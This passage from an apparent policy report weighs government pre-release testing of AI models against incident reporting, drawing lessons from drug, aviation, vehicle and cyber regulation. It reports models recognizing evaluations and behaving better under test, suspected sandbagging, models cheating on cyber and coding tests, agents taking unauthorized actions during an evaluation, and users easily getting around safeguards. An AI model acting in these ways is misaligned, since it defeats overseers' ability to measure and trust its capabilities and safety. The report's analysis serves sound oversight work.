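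Testing is a poor choice for the twenty smaller incidents. A test would have to prevent more than three-quarters of the $400 million in losses to justify its $310 million cost, and many of those losses might depend on how customers used the model. Testing and incident reporting mostly prevent different losses, so a government that can afford both does not have to pick only the one with the better total.

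### Who is accountable

Critics of government testing worry that it lets developers shift the blame. After an accident, a company could say that officials had examined the model and allowed its release. That would not necessarily protect the company under American negligence law. When Kolstad and colleagues wrote in 1987, no court accepted compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defense. A jury might still treat a good test result as evidence of reasonable care, and Congress could make such a result a complete defense by law.

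A test can also make a developer more accountable. If a company released a model despite an alarming report under S. 2938 and the predicted harm occurred, victims would have strong evidence that the company knew of the danger, provided classification rules let them see the report. The argument about blame is strongest against full licensing and weaker against a testing mandate that leaves the release decision to the developer.

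Officials may also regulate too strictly or too leniently. Guerreiro and colleagues see a significant risk of *regulatory capture*, in which dominant firms shape the rules to suit themselves. A large AI company might welcome a $310 million test if its smaller rivals could not afford one. Testers might also be lenient with companies they hope to work for later.

Officials can also be too cautious. The public would know who had approved a model that caused a disaster, but few people would notice a medical discovery that a review delayed by six months. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to keep asking for more tests. Deadlines and a right of appeal can limit this. Letting developers release a model if officials miss the deadline would limit it further, but would also reward developers for slowing down the review.

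Reporting gives officials less power to delay products, which reduces the damage from excessive caution. It does not prevent regulatory capture, because an agency friendly to industry could ignore the reports it received or define incidents narrowly.

The main weakness of reporting is that companies may hide incidents that could be used against them. In Kaplow and Shavell's model (*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, 1994), someone who has done harm reports it only if the penalty for reporting is no greater than the penalty for hiding it multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

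For an AI developer, the cost of reporting an incident would mostly be lost customers and legal trouble. Suppose that cost is $5 million and the chance of getting caught hiding the incident is 10 percent. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine for hiding it would be $100,000, so a company that cared only about money would hide it. Under Moran's bill, hiding the incident for 60 days past the deadline could cost $120 million, an expected fine of $12 million, so the company would report it. If the chance of getting caught were only 3 percent, the expected fine under Moran's bill would be $3.6 million, and the company would still hide the incident.

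Legislators can therefore encourage reports by increasing the fine, improving detection through audits and whistleblowers, or reducing what firms lose by reporting. Larger fines alone may not be enough. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that firms suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives trade secrets as another reason firms don't report. It cites European aviation as a field that combines compulsory reporting with non-punitive treatment.

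But in Kaplow and Shavell's model, complete immunity for reporting would remove deterrence, because people decide whether to do something harmful by considering whichever is lower, the penalty for reporting it or the expected penalty for hiding it. A reporting penalty just below the expected penalty for hiding would produce honest reports with almost no loss of deterrence, and it would save the government the cost of investigating people who had already confessed.

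Moran's bill does not grant complete immunity, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a still narrower *safe harbor*, a conditional legal protection. To qualify for a reduced penalty or immunity, a company would have to find the violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and fix it, and some serious or bad-faith cases would not qualify. This version keeps more of the deterrent, but a company unsure whether its case was too serious to qualify might still say nothing.

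## What tests before release can and cannot detect

The worked example assumed that a test catches 60 percent of dangerous models, but nobody knows the true figure for any real test. Researchers can check narrower things, such as whether a score stays about the same when testing conditions change and whether it predicts what people manage to do with the model.

### From a threat to a judgment

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Testers start with a *threat model*, a description of who might cause the harm and how the AI would help them. They choose tasks that resemble parts of that threat and try to get the model to perform at its best, a step called *elicitation*. Then they score the attempts and use the scores to judge the danger.

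The same subject can require quite different tests. According to MCNAIR's review of the biological and chemical risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic therefore focuses its assessment on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work, which a test designed around novices would not measure.

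For example, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. In one, called "capture-the-flag", the model had to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at the expert-level challenges 73 percent of the time, while no model could complete them before April 2025.

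Each challenge tests specific skills in isolation, but a real attack combines many, so UK AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

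To bring out the model's full ability, the testers explicitly directed it to attack and let it use up to 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, in each attempt. UK AISI also runs tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. These conditions can be dangerous. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes unauthorized actions that AI agents took during such a test in July 2026, and CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that OpenAI's break-in that month also began during an evaluation.

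UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. The simulated network had no human defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the testers could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

Failed tests also need careful interpretation. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial equipment. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether it could attack a factory or power plant.

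CAISI, the American testing body, has also published evaluations, including some of Chinese models. It judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was well behind the best closed American models. UK AISI's tests gave a similar result. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a model several months older. The agreement between the two agencies is some evidence that the ranking is right, but it came too late to affect the release, and anyone could already download the weights.

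### Scores that change with the budget and the tools

A score of 3 in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. CAISI's cyber score for the Chinese model Kimi K3 also had an unusually wide margin of error, because it came from a single set of 41 tasks.

A model's test results can depend more on the computing budget than on chance. In UK AISI's research on its simulated networks, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, and the person running the model needed no special skill. Working with the security company Irregular, the institute also found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in such tests, solving some tasks for the first time. A government that tested on a small budget could therefore clear a model that a better-funded attacker would find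 much more useful than it appeared in the test.

Testers sometimes deliberately limit how many tokens a model can use. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks so that it can compare them over time. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Once a model solves every task, the test can no longer measure how much better the next model is. A law that named a particular test might therefore be out of date before any model was tested under it.

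A newer version of Mythos Preview, under the same public name, then took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A testing mandate would need to specify which version officials receive, since a developer could keep improving a model after handing it over.

Other problems make scores too high. CAISI found that models had sometimes looked up the answers online during a cyber test. Models can also do well because the questions were in their training data. OpenAI worried about this after GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of developing attacks from known software flaws, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

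When a model cheats on a test, its score can become almost meaningless. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to estimate how many hours of human work a software task could require before the model's success rate fell to 50%. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

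METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. Its evaluators could reach a useful judgment without a reliable score, but applying a numerical pass mark set by law would have required choosing one of the three figures.

### Models that recognize tests

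A behavioral test can also mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. In 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that Anthropic's model told its evaluators it suspected a test, or refused to answer, about 13 percent of the time, much more than earlier models. It generally behaved unusually well after recognizing a test.

Anthropic then suppressed the internal patterns that seemed to represent the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Misbehavior increased in some cases, which suggests that the model had been behaving better because it recognized the tests. Even with the patterns suppressed, it behaved at least as well as its predecessors, so recognition explained only part of its good scores. An official would need access to the model's internal workings to repeat this experiment, which is a reason to support the access to weights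 that S. 2938 would require.

Newer models also show signs of recognizing that they are being tested. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1 percent of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. That figure is not comparable with the 13 percent for Claude, which came from different tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, the safety document accompanying GPT-6.2 Astra, as reporting even more signs of recognition than in GPT-6 Astra. Such measurements may be too low, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

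A model's recognition that it is being tested is mainly a problem for tests of behavior, such as whether it deceives its users without being asked to. It matters less when testers openly tell a model to break into a network and watch whether it succeeds. A test of ability gives a wrong result only if the model holds back, which is known as *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform without detection, but largely in experiments that instructed it to evade monitoring. Those experiments did not establish that it holds back unprompted.

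Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra was sandbagging in biology, or deliberately performing below its ability. OpenAI's own tests found little progress over GPT-6 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Another outside group, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. Sandbagging would explain the disagreement, but so would differences in the skills the three groups tested. Either way, an agency relying on only one of them could have reached the wrong conclusion.

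Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. Anthropic rewrote artificial-looking tests and filtered out implausible ones, and both changes reduced how often models recognized that they were being tested, across ten models. But OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting.

### What novices could do in a laboratory

Models can also do well on a knowledge test and still give people little practical help. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models like it could help beginners do real laboratory work.

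In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, took part in a randomized trial. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks modeled on the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

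Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. But the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

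The trial was good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19 and 40 percent, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Since the internet group's success rate was 6.6 percent, doubling the odds would give the AI group a rate of about 12 percent, which would be an important increase for someone worried about bioterrorism.

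The trial cannot show that models released since then are safe, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Some of the participants' difficulties arose because models recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, mistakes that better models could avoid. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that AI agents can now carry out some biological design work themselves instead of explaining it to a user. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, frontier models consistently matched or beat biologists with doctorates on well-documented procedures, though results on more creative tasks were mixed.

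Other obstacles, such as learning manual techniques, may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and models working alone often did better still.

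Hong and colleagues' result is therefore most useful as a baseline for later trials, but few later results are public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed, and cites work in which current models accurately guided a user through producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices were asked to write a plan but did no laboratory work. Reflection's laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, were still at an early stage.

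Such trials are also hard to fit into a release schedule. One of the people who ran the 2025 trial wrote in an essay published by METR (2026) that four frontier models came out while the trial was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is small for an AI company, but it took four people more than a year to prepare and run. The eight weeks in the laboratory alone would be much longer than the 21 days of access in Senator Warner's bill.

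The METR essay proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that each new model gets. This seems sensible if the developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after a later trial goes badly, but not if the weights are already public.

### Dangers that appear only in use

Some dangers arise only after testers have examined a model. Gailmard and colleagues argue that many risks depend heavily on context and may become apparent only after release, partly because other companies adapt a model for their own purposes and can weaken its safety features. If a hospital connected a model to its email and patient records, a tester who had examined the model months earlier would not know which files it could open or whether staff would check its messages before they were sent.

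The table separates dangers by how much testers can learn about them before release.

| Danger | Can testers find it before release? | What might they miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at hacking or weapons science | Often | Abilities that need a larger budget or better tools |
| Weak safeguards against misuse | Partly | Tricks that users invent later |
| Harmful behavior that nobody requested | Partly | Behavior that appears only when the model does not recognize a test |
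| Harm through tools that customers connect | Rarely | Permissions and data particular to each customer |
| Danger added by an update or fine-tuning | Only by testing again | Any change since the last test |
| Small harms that add up across many users | Rarely | Patterns that are visible only at scale |

Testers do not always try to cover even the dangers that tests can partly detect. In an assessment of OpenAI models, SecureBio did not systematically check whether users could get around the safeguards, and said it was uncertain how well they would withstand a determined user. Zhang found that 89.6 percent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. Testing a model's abilities and testing its safeguards are separate tasks, and a mandate that required only "an evaluation" might produce just one of them.

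Testing and reporting suit different harms. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends quick response for harms that are frequent and spread rapidly, and dangerous-capability tests before release where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. This division works fairly well for the catastrophic risks in American bills, since weapons knowledge and hacking skill are among the easier things to test in advance. It works less well for loss of control, because that depends on both the model's behavior and the systems it can reach.

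### What an imperfect test can still catch

Tests before release are better at catching clear dangers than at certifying that a model is safe. If a model takes over a simulated network without cheating, it has the necessary skills, even if the test was flawed in other ways. If it fails, the testers may have used too small a budget or the wrong tools. A law could therefore treat a dangerous result as a reason to act and a reassuring one as provisional.

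Developers already act on bad results. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company strengthened its protections and released the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. These were the company's own decisions, and a less cautious developer could have ignored the same evidence.

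The science of testing models is still immature, as Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025, and it may not be catching up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that as models improve, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Even so, the clearest findings so far, such as a model taking over a network that no model had taken over before, did not require a precise score. This weakens the case a critic of mandates could make for waiting until tests improve.

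Governments can also bring knowledge that companies lack. The details of nuclear weapons are secret, so a developer's staff may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about them is nearly right or nonsense, but a government scientist with a security clearance could. Officials could design tasks around what they know of terrorist groups' plans. Anthropic has listed red-teaming with CAISI among the biological tests for one of its models, so a route for this kind of help already exists.

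However, secrecy makes a test's flaws harder to find. Outside researchers could find the weaknesses in Hong and colleagues' trial because its methods and numbers were public. If a classified test used too small a budget or contained a faulty task, only the few people allowed to see it could notice.

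## The record of drug, aviation, vehicle and cybersecurity regulation

Companies have long sold technologies that, like AI, they could test only imperfectly beforehand. American officials have regulated drugs and aircraft for generations, and more recently they have tried to learn from crashes of automated cars and from cyberattacks. The record shows what testing missed, what came to light later, how fast officials acted and what led people to report incidents. It cannot show how many deaths the testing or reporting requirements prevented, because no country has imposed them at random on some companies and not others.

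### Drugs

In 1937, more than 100 people in the United States died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had sold without safety testing. The next year, as Gailmard and colleagues recount, Congress required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before marketing a new drug. In 1962, it also required them to show that a drug worked and to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of adverse reactions.

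FDA approval is stricter than anything in the AI bills except full licensing. Manufacturers still design and run the trials themselves, while the FDA approves the designs and inspects the trials, according to AI Now Institute's *Appendix 3* (2024). The FDA usually requires two or more well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. A similar AI law would require officials to approve a developer's test plan in advance, which neither S. 2938 nor Senator Warner's frontier testing bill would do.

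Even good trials miss some harms. MDedge, a medical news site, notes that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 10 percent chance of occurring in a trial of 1,000 people, and a harm that takes a year to develop will not appear in a six-month trial.

A 2017 study by Downing and colleagues tracked safety problems that emerged after approval in all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, with follow-up until February 2017. Fricker, who reported the results for the medical news service ecancer, lists 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. Ten years after approval, 30.8 percent of the drugs had had at least one of these events. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years, about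 five times the median review time of 311 days.

Only 1.4 percent of the drugs left the market for safety reasons, and a new warning often tells doctors which patients should avoid a drug that still helps others, so the figure of almost a third should not be read as a failure rate. The study also could not count the dangerous drugs that trials kept off the market, and keeping them off is the main purpose of approval.

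The figures also depend heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* looked at 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster process from 2011 to 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, or 69 percent, after a median of 2.2 years. That count included additions to the ordinary warnings on a drug's label. Counting only the three kinds of event in Downing's study would give at most 12 drugs, or 23 percent. These two studies therefore don't show that faster approval lets more dangerous drugs through, although *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites others that link faster approval to more safety problems.

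Drug manufacturers must report serious and unexpected reactions to the FDA within 15 days. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily, but they seldom do. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) compared the reactions that researchers found through intensive monitoring with those that reached official reporting systems. Across 37 studies from 12 countries, a median of 94 percent went unreported.

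Doctors were not much better at reporting serious reactions. In general practice, the median share left unreported was 80 percent for serious reactions and 95 percent for all reactions. In hospitals, it was 95 percent even for serious ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4 percent of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring program. The symptoms are hard to overlook, so most doctors presumably recognized the illness and did not report it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) set out to update an earlier review, which had found that professionals' knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to under-reporting.

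These rates mostly describe busy doctors with no legal duty to report, so the 94 percent figure is not a sound estimate for AI developers. But a manufacturer can report only what it hears about, and an AI developer also depends on its customers to learn about many kinds of harm.

Drug reporting can still work because the same harm happens to many people. Suppose each case of a reaction has an independent 6 percent chance of being reported. The chance of receiving no reports would be 54 percent after ten cases, but only 0.2 percent after 100. Officials can also look for harm without waiting for reports. The Vaccine Safety Datalink uses medical records, and Gailmard and colleagues cite evidence that continuously analyzing its data helps detect problems sooner. AI developers have comparable records in their usage logs, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials routine access to them.

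### Aviation

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, its manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets safety standards. The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's own engineers do much of the checking on its behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX received this certification in March 2017. Its new software could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alarms would affect the pilots. Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure that set off those alarms.

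After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the plane keep flying. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, more than four months after the first. Officials had known about the fault for most of that time, so a faster incident report would not have helped unless it had also changed their judgment of the danger.

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation have also been able to report near misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes the names from reports. People who unintentionally break a rule and report it within ten days can avoid a fine or the suspension of their license. This immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and the FAA can still use other evidence to find that someone broke a rule.

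People have good reason to trust this arrangement because NASA cannot punish them and the protection covers the person who made the mistake. Representative Moran's bill would protect the developer that files a report, which is less reassuring to an engineer who caused the incident and might lose their job over it.

Gailmard and colleagues warn, however, that voluntary systems can suffer from under-reporting even when they offer legal protection, and the similar program for railroads attracted few companies. They list a separate system in which pilots and controllers must report near collisions in flight. Since nobody knows how many near misses go unreported, a rise in voluntary reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report.

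When a plane crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It can subpoena witnesses and records. It publishes its findings and makes recommendations, to which the Department of Transportation must respond, but it cannot fine anyone or order a change to an aircraft. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have somewhat less reason to resist its questions. Because the board is independent, it can also criticize the Federal Aviation Administration, which would find it harder to investigate a design it had approved.

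A September 2026 bill from Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would create a similar body for AI, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Its five members would serve five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party, as at the NTSB. The board would investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, including narrowly averted attacks. It could subpoena witnesses but would not assign blame.

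The FRONTIER Act has no investigator of this kind. But Markey's board would apparently have no role if terrorists used a model to design a biological weapon, because it would cover only hacking.

### Automated vehicles

Automated cars are the closest thing to a test of incident reporting without approval before sale. American carmakers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which cover parts such as brakes and mirrors but not how well software drives. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first standards for driving performance, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). A month earlier, the agency had dropped a proposed voluntary program for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To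 Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

NHTSA has relied heavily on crash reports. In June 2021, it ordered 108 companies to report crashes, some within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covered both fully automated driving and driver assistance that can steer and brake while a person supervises.

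The agency has since relaxed the deadlines. In 2023, it gave companies five days to report less serious crashes, according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023). Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report even deaths, a change the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as part of an effort to streamline reporting.

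Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and one of these things happened:

- Someone died or went to the hospital.
- A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- An airbag deployed.
- A tow truck removed a vehicle, if the crash involved an automated vehicle and not just driver assistance.

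For automated vehicles, companies must also file monthly reports on many lesser crashes, such as those likely to have caused more than $1,000 in damage. The five days start when a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts, so it cannot delay the deadline by investigating slowly, as it might under California's AI law. Companies that file late or untruthful reports can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day per violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

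Despite these strict rules, the data have serious problems. A company whose cars automatically send it crash data will report more crashes than one whose cars do not, even if its cars are no more dangerous. NHTSA found in 2024 that Tesla mostly received such data when an airbag deployed, which happens in only about 18 percent of crashes that police record. The order also does not require companies to report the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential, so the public may not learn what happened.

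A company can also leave the most important fact out of its report. In October 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged them about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash. The state could act that quickly because, unlike the federal government, it required permits.

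Federal action has usually been slower. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, and Tesla recalled about 2 million cars 28 months later, in December 2023.

Some hazards never appear in crash data. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Cars had blocked ambulances and driven into active emergency scenes. A patient could die because an ambulance was blocked, but the order would not require a report without a collision, so NHTSA evidently learned of the problem some other way.

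The reporting duty is also less secure than one set by statute. NHTSA said in 2025 that it would propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. But in 2026 it was still asking the White House budget office to reinstate its approval to collect the reports for another three years. The request drew fourteen public comments (US Department of Transportation, 2026). Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's safety work.

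### Cybersecurity

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022. It would require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and transportation to report a substantial cyberattack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. More than four and a half years later, no company has had to file a report under the act, because the requirement depends on a federal rule that has not taken effect.

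The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, not to be confused with CAISI, which tests AI models) must write that rule. The act required a final version by fall 2025, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The agency missed that deadline and then a new target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House on October 1, where it was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

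Much of the delay comes from a dispute over who must report and what counts as an incident. The proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). Industry groups have objected to its scope and its overlap with other federal reporting duties. Lawmakers quoted in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) say CISA has lost about a third of its staff since early 2025. The agency will be able to subpoena companies that don't report, but it will have fewer people to read the reports it receives.

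Legislators writing AI laws can avoid the first of these problems by putting the definitions in the statute. California did this in SB 53, which took effect about three months after the governor signed it. Moran's bill would leave the choice of covered models to the Commerce Department, so a late rule could delay the whole duty. AI laws will also cover far fewer companies, which should make the rules easier to settle.

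Officials have done useful work without compulsory reports. Gailmard and colleagues describe a CISA program that warned more than 7,600 organizations about vulnerabilities in their systems and led to the repair of more than 3 million of these flaws. In November 2026, CISA also updated its voluntary reporting form to use a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods. This lets analysts see when two companies suffered the same kind of attack, even if their staff would have described it differently.

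The government's Cyber Safety Review Board, which was somewhat like the NTSB, reviewed the most serious cyberattacks. It brought together officials and private experts, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*, but it could only give advice and had no subpoena power.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known investigation concerned a 2023 attack in which hackers linked to China used a Microsoft signing key to get into email accounts. The attack affected 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary (Industrial Cyber, *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*). In March 2024 the board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*) and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

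The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes failures that a 72-hour report would probably not have contained. Microsoft did not detect the theft of its key and learned of the intrusion from a customer. It then published an inaccurate account of the likely cause, which it admitted to the board in November 2023 but did not correct until March 2024, after repeated questions. The board got these answers because Microsoft cooperated, and another company could have refused.

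The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. At the time, they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, according to *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026). Puri, a critic of the decision, links it to later attacks, but the link is hard to establish. The board took about nine months to explain the Microsoft breach, so it was better suited to preventing a repeat than to stopping an attack in progress.

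The board existed under an executive order, so it was easy to abolish. The NTSB was established by statute and its members serve fixed terms, but this gives limited protection. President Trump removed a member in 2025 before the member's term ended.

| Industry | What did testing miss? | What came to light later? | How fast was the response? | Why did people report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Rare reactions and slow-developing harms | New warnings or other safety actions for almost a third of drugs | Median of 4.2 years from approval to the first safety event | A legal duty for manufacturers; doctors mostly did not report |
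| Aviation | The effect of several alarms on 737 MAX pilots | A design flaw, after a fatal crash | More than four months from the first crash to the grounding | Confidentiality and limited immunity |
| Automated vehicles | No federal test of driving ability existed | Crashes, but with gaps and no mileage | 28 months from the start of the Autopilot investigation to the recall | Daily fines |
| Cybersecurity | No general federal test before sale existed | Avoidable errors at Microsoft | About nine months from the discovery of the breach to the board's report | Mostly voluntary cooperation |

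### How well the comparison fits AI

Drugs and aircraft change slowly enough for officials to learn about them. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, so a warning issued four years later still applies to what patients are taking. AI developers release new models every few months, so a warning that took four years would probably concern a model few people still used. It could still be useful if later models had the same flaw, but someone would have to check whether they did. Automated cars are a better comparison because manufacturers also change their software often. Their record suggests that frequent updates make incident reports more necessary but no easier to interpret.

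An AI developer can withdraw a model from all its users at once unless it has published the weights, whereas a carmaker has to reach every owner to carry out a recall. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA issued new instructions and kept monitoring the plane, which it could still ground later. The same response would be especially risky for a model with published weights, because officials could not withdraw it later.

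Finding the cause of an AI incident can also be harder. Air crash investigators have wreckage and flight recorders, and a doctor with a sick patient usually knows which drugs the patient took. A company that suffers a cyberattack may not know whether AI was involved. NHTSA's 30-second rule partly solves this problem by requiring carmakers to report a crash when the system was on, whether or not the system was at fault. An AI law could require a report whenever an AI agent had been operating a system shortly before serious harm occurred there. Such a rule would work badly for ordinary chatbots, because many criminals will have used one for something unrelated to their crime.

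Drug and aviation regulators also don't have to worry about attackers learning from their safety warnings. If officials publish a trick that gets around an AI model's safeguards, other people can try it before developers fix the problem. Cybersecurity is therefore the closest comparison for deliberate misuse of AI, but it offers the least evidence about compulsory federal reporting.

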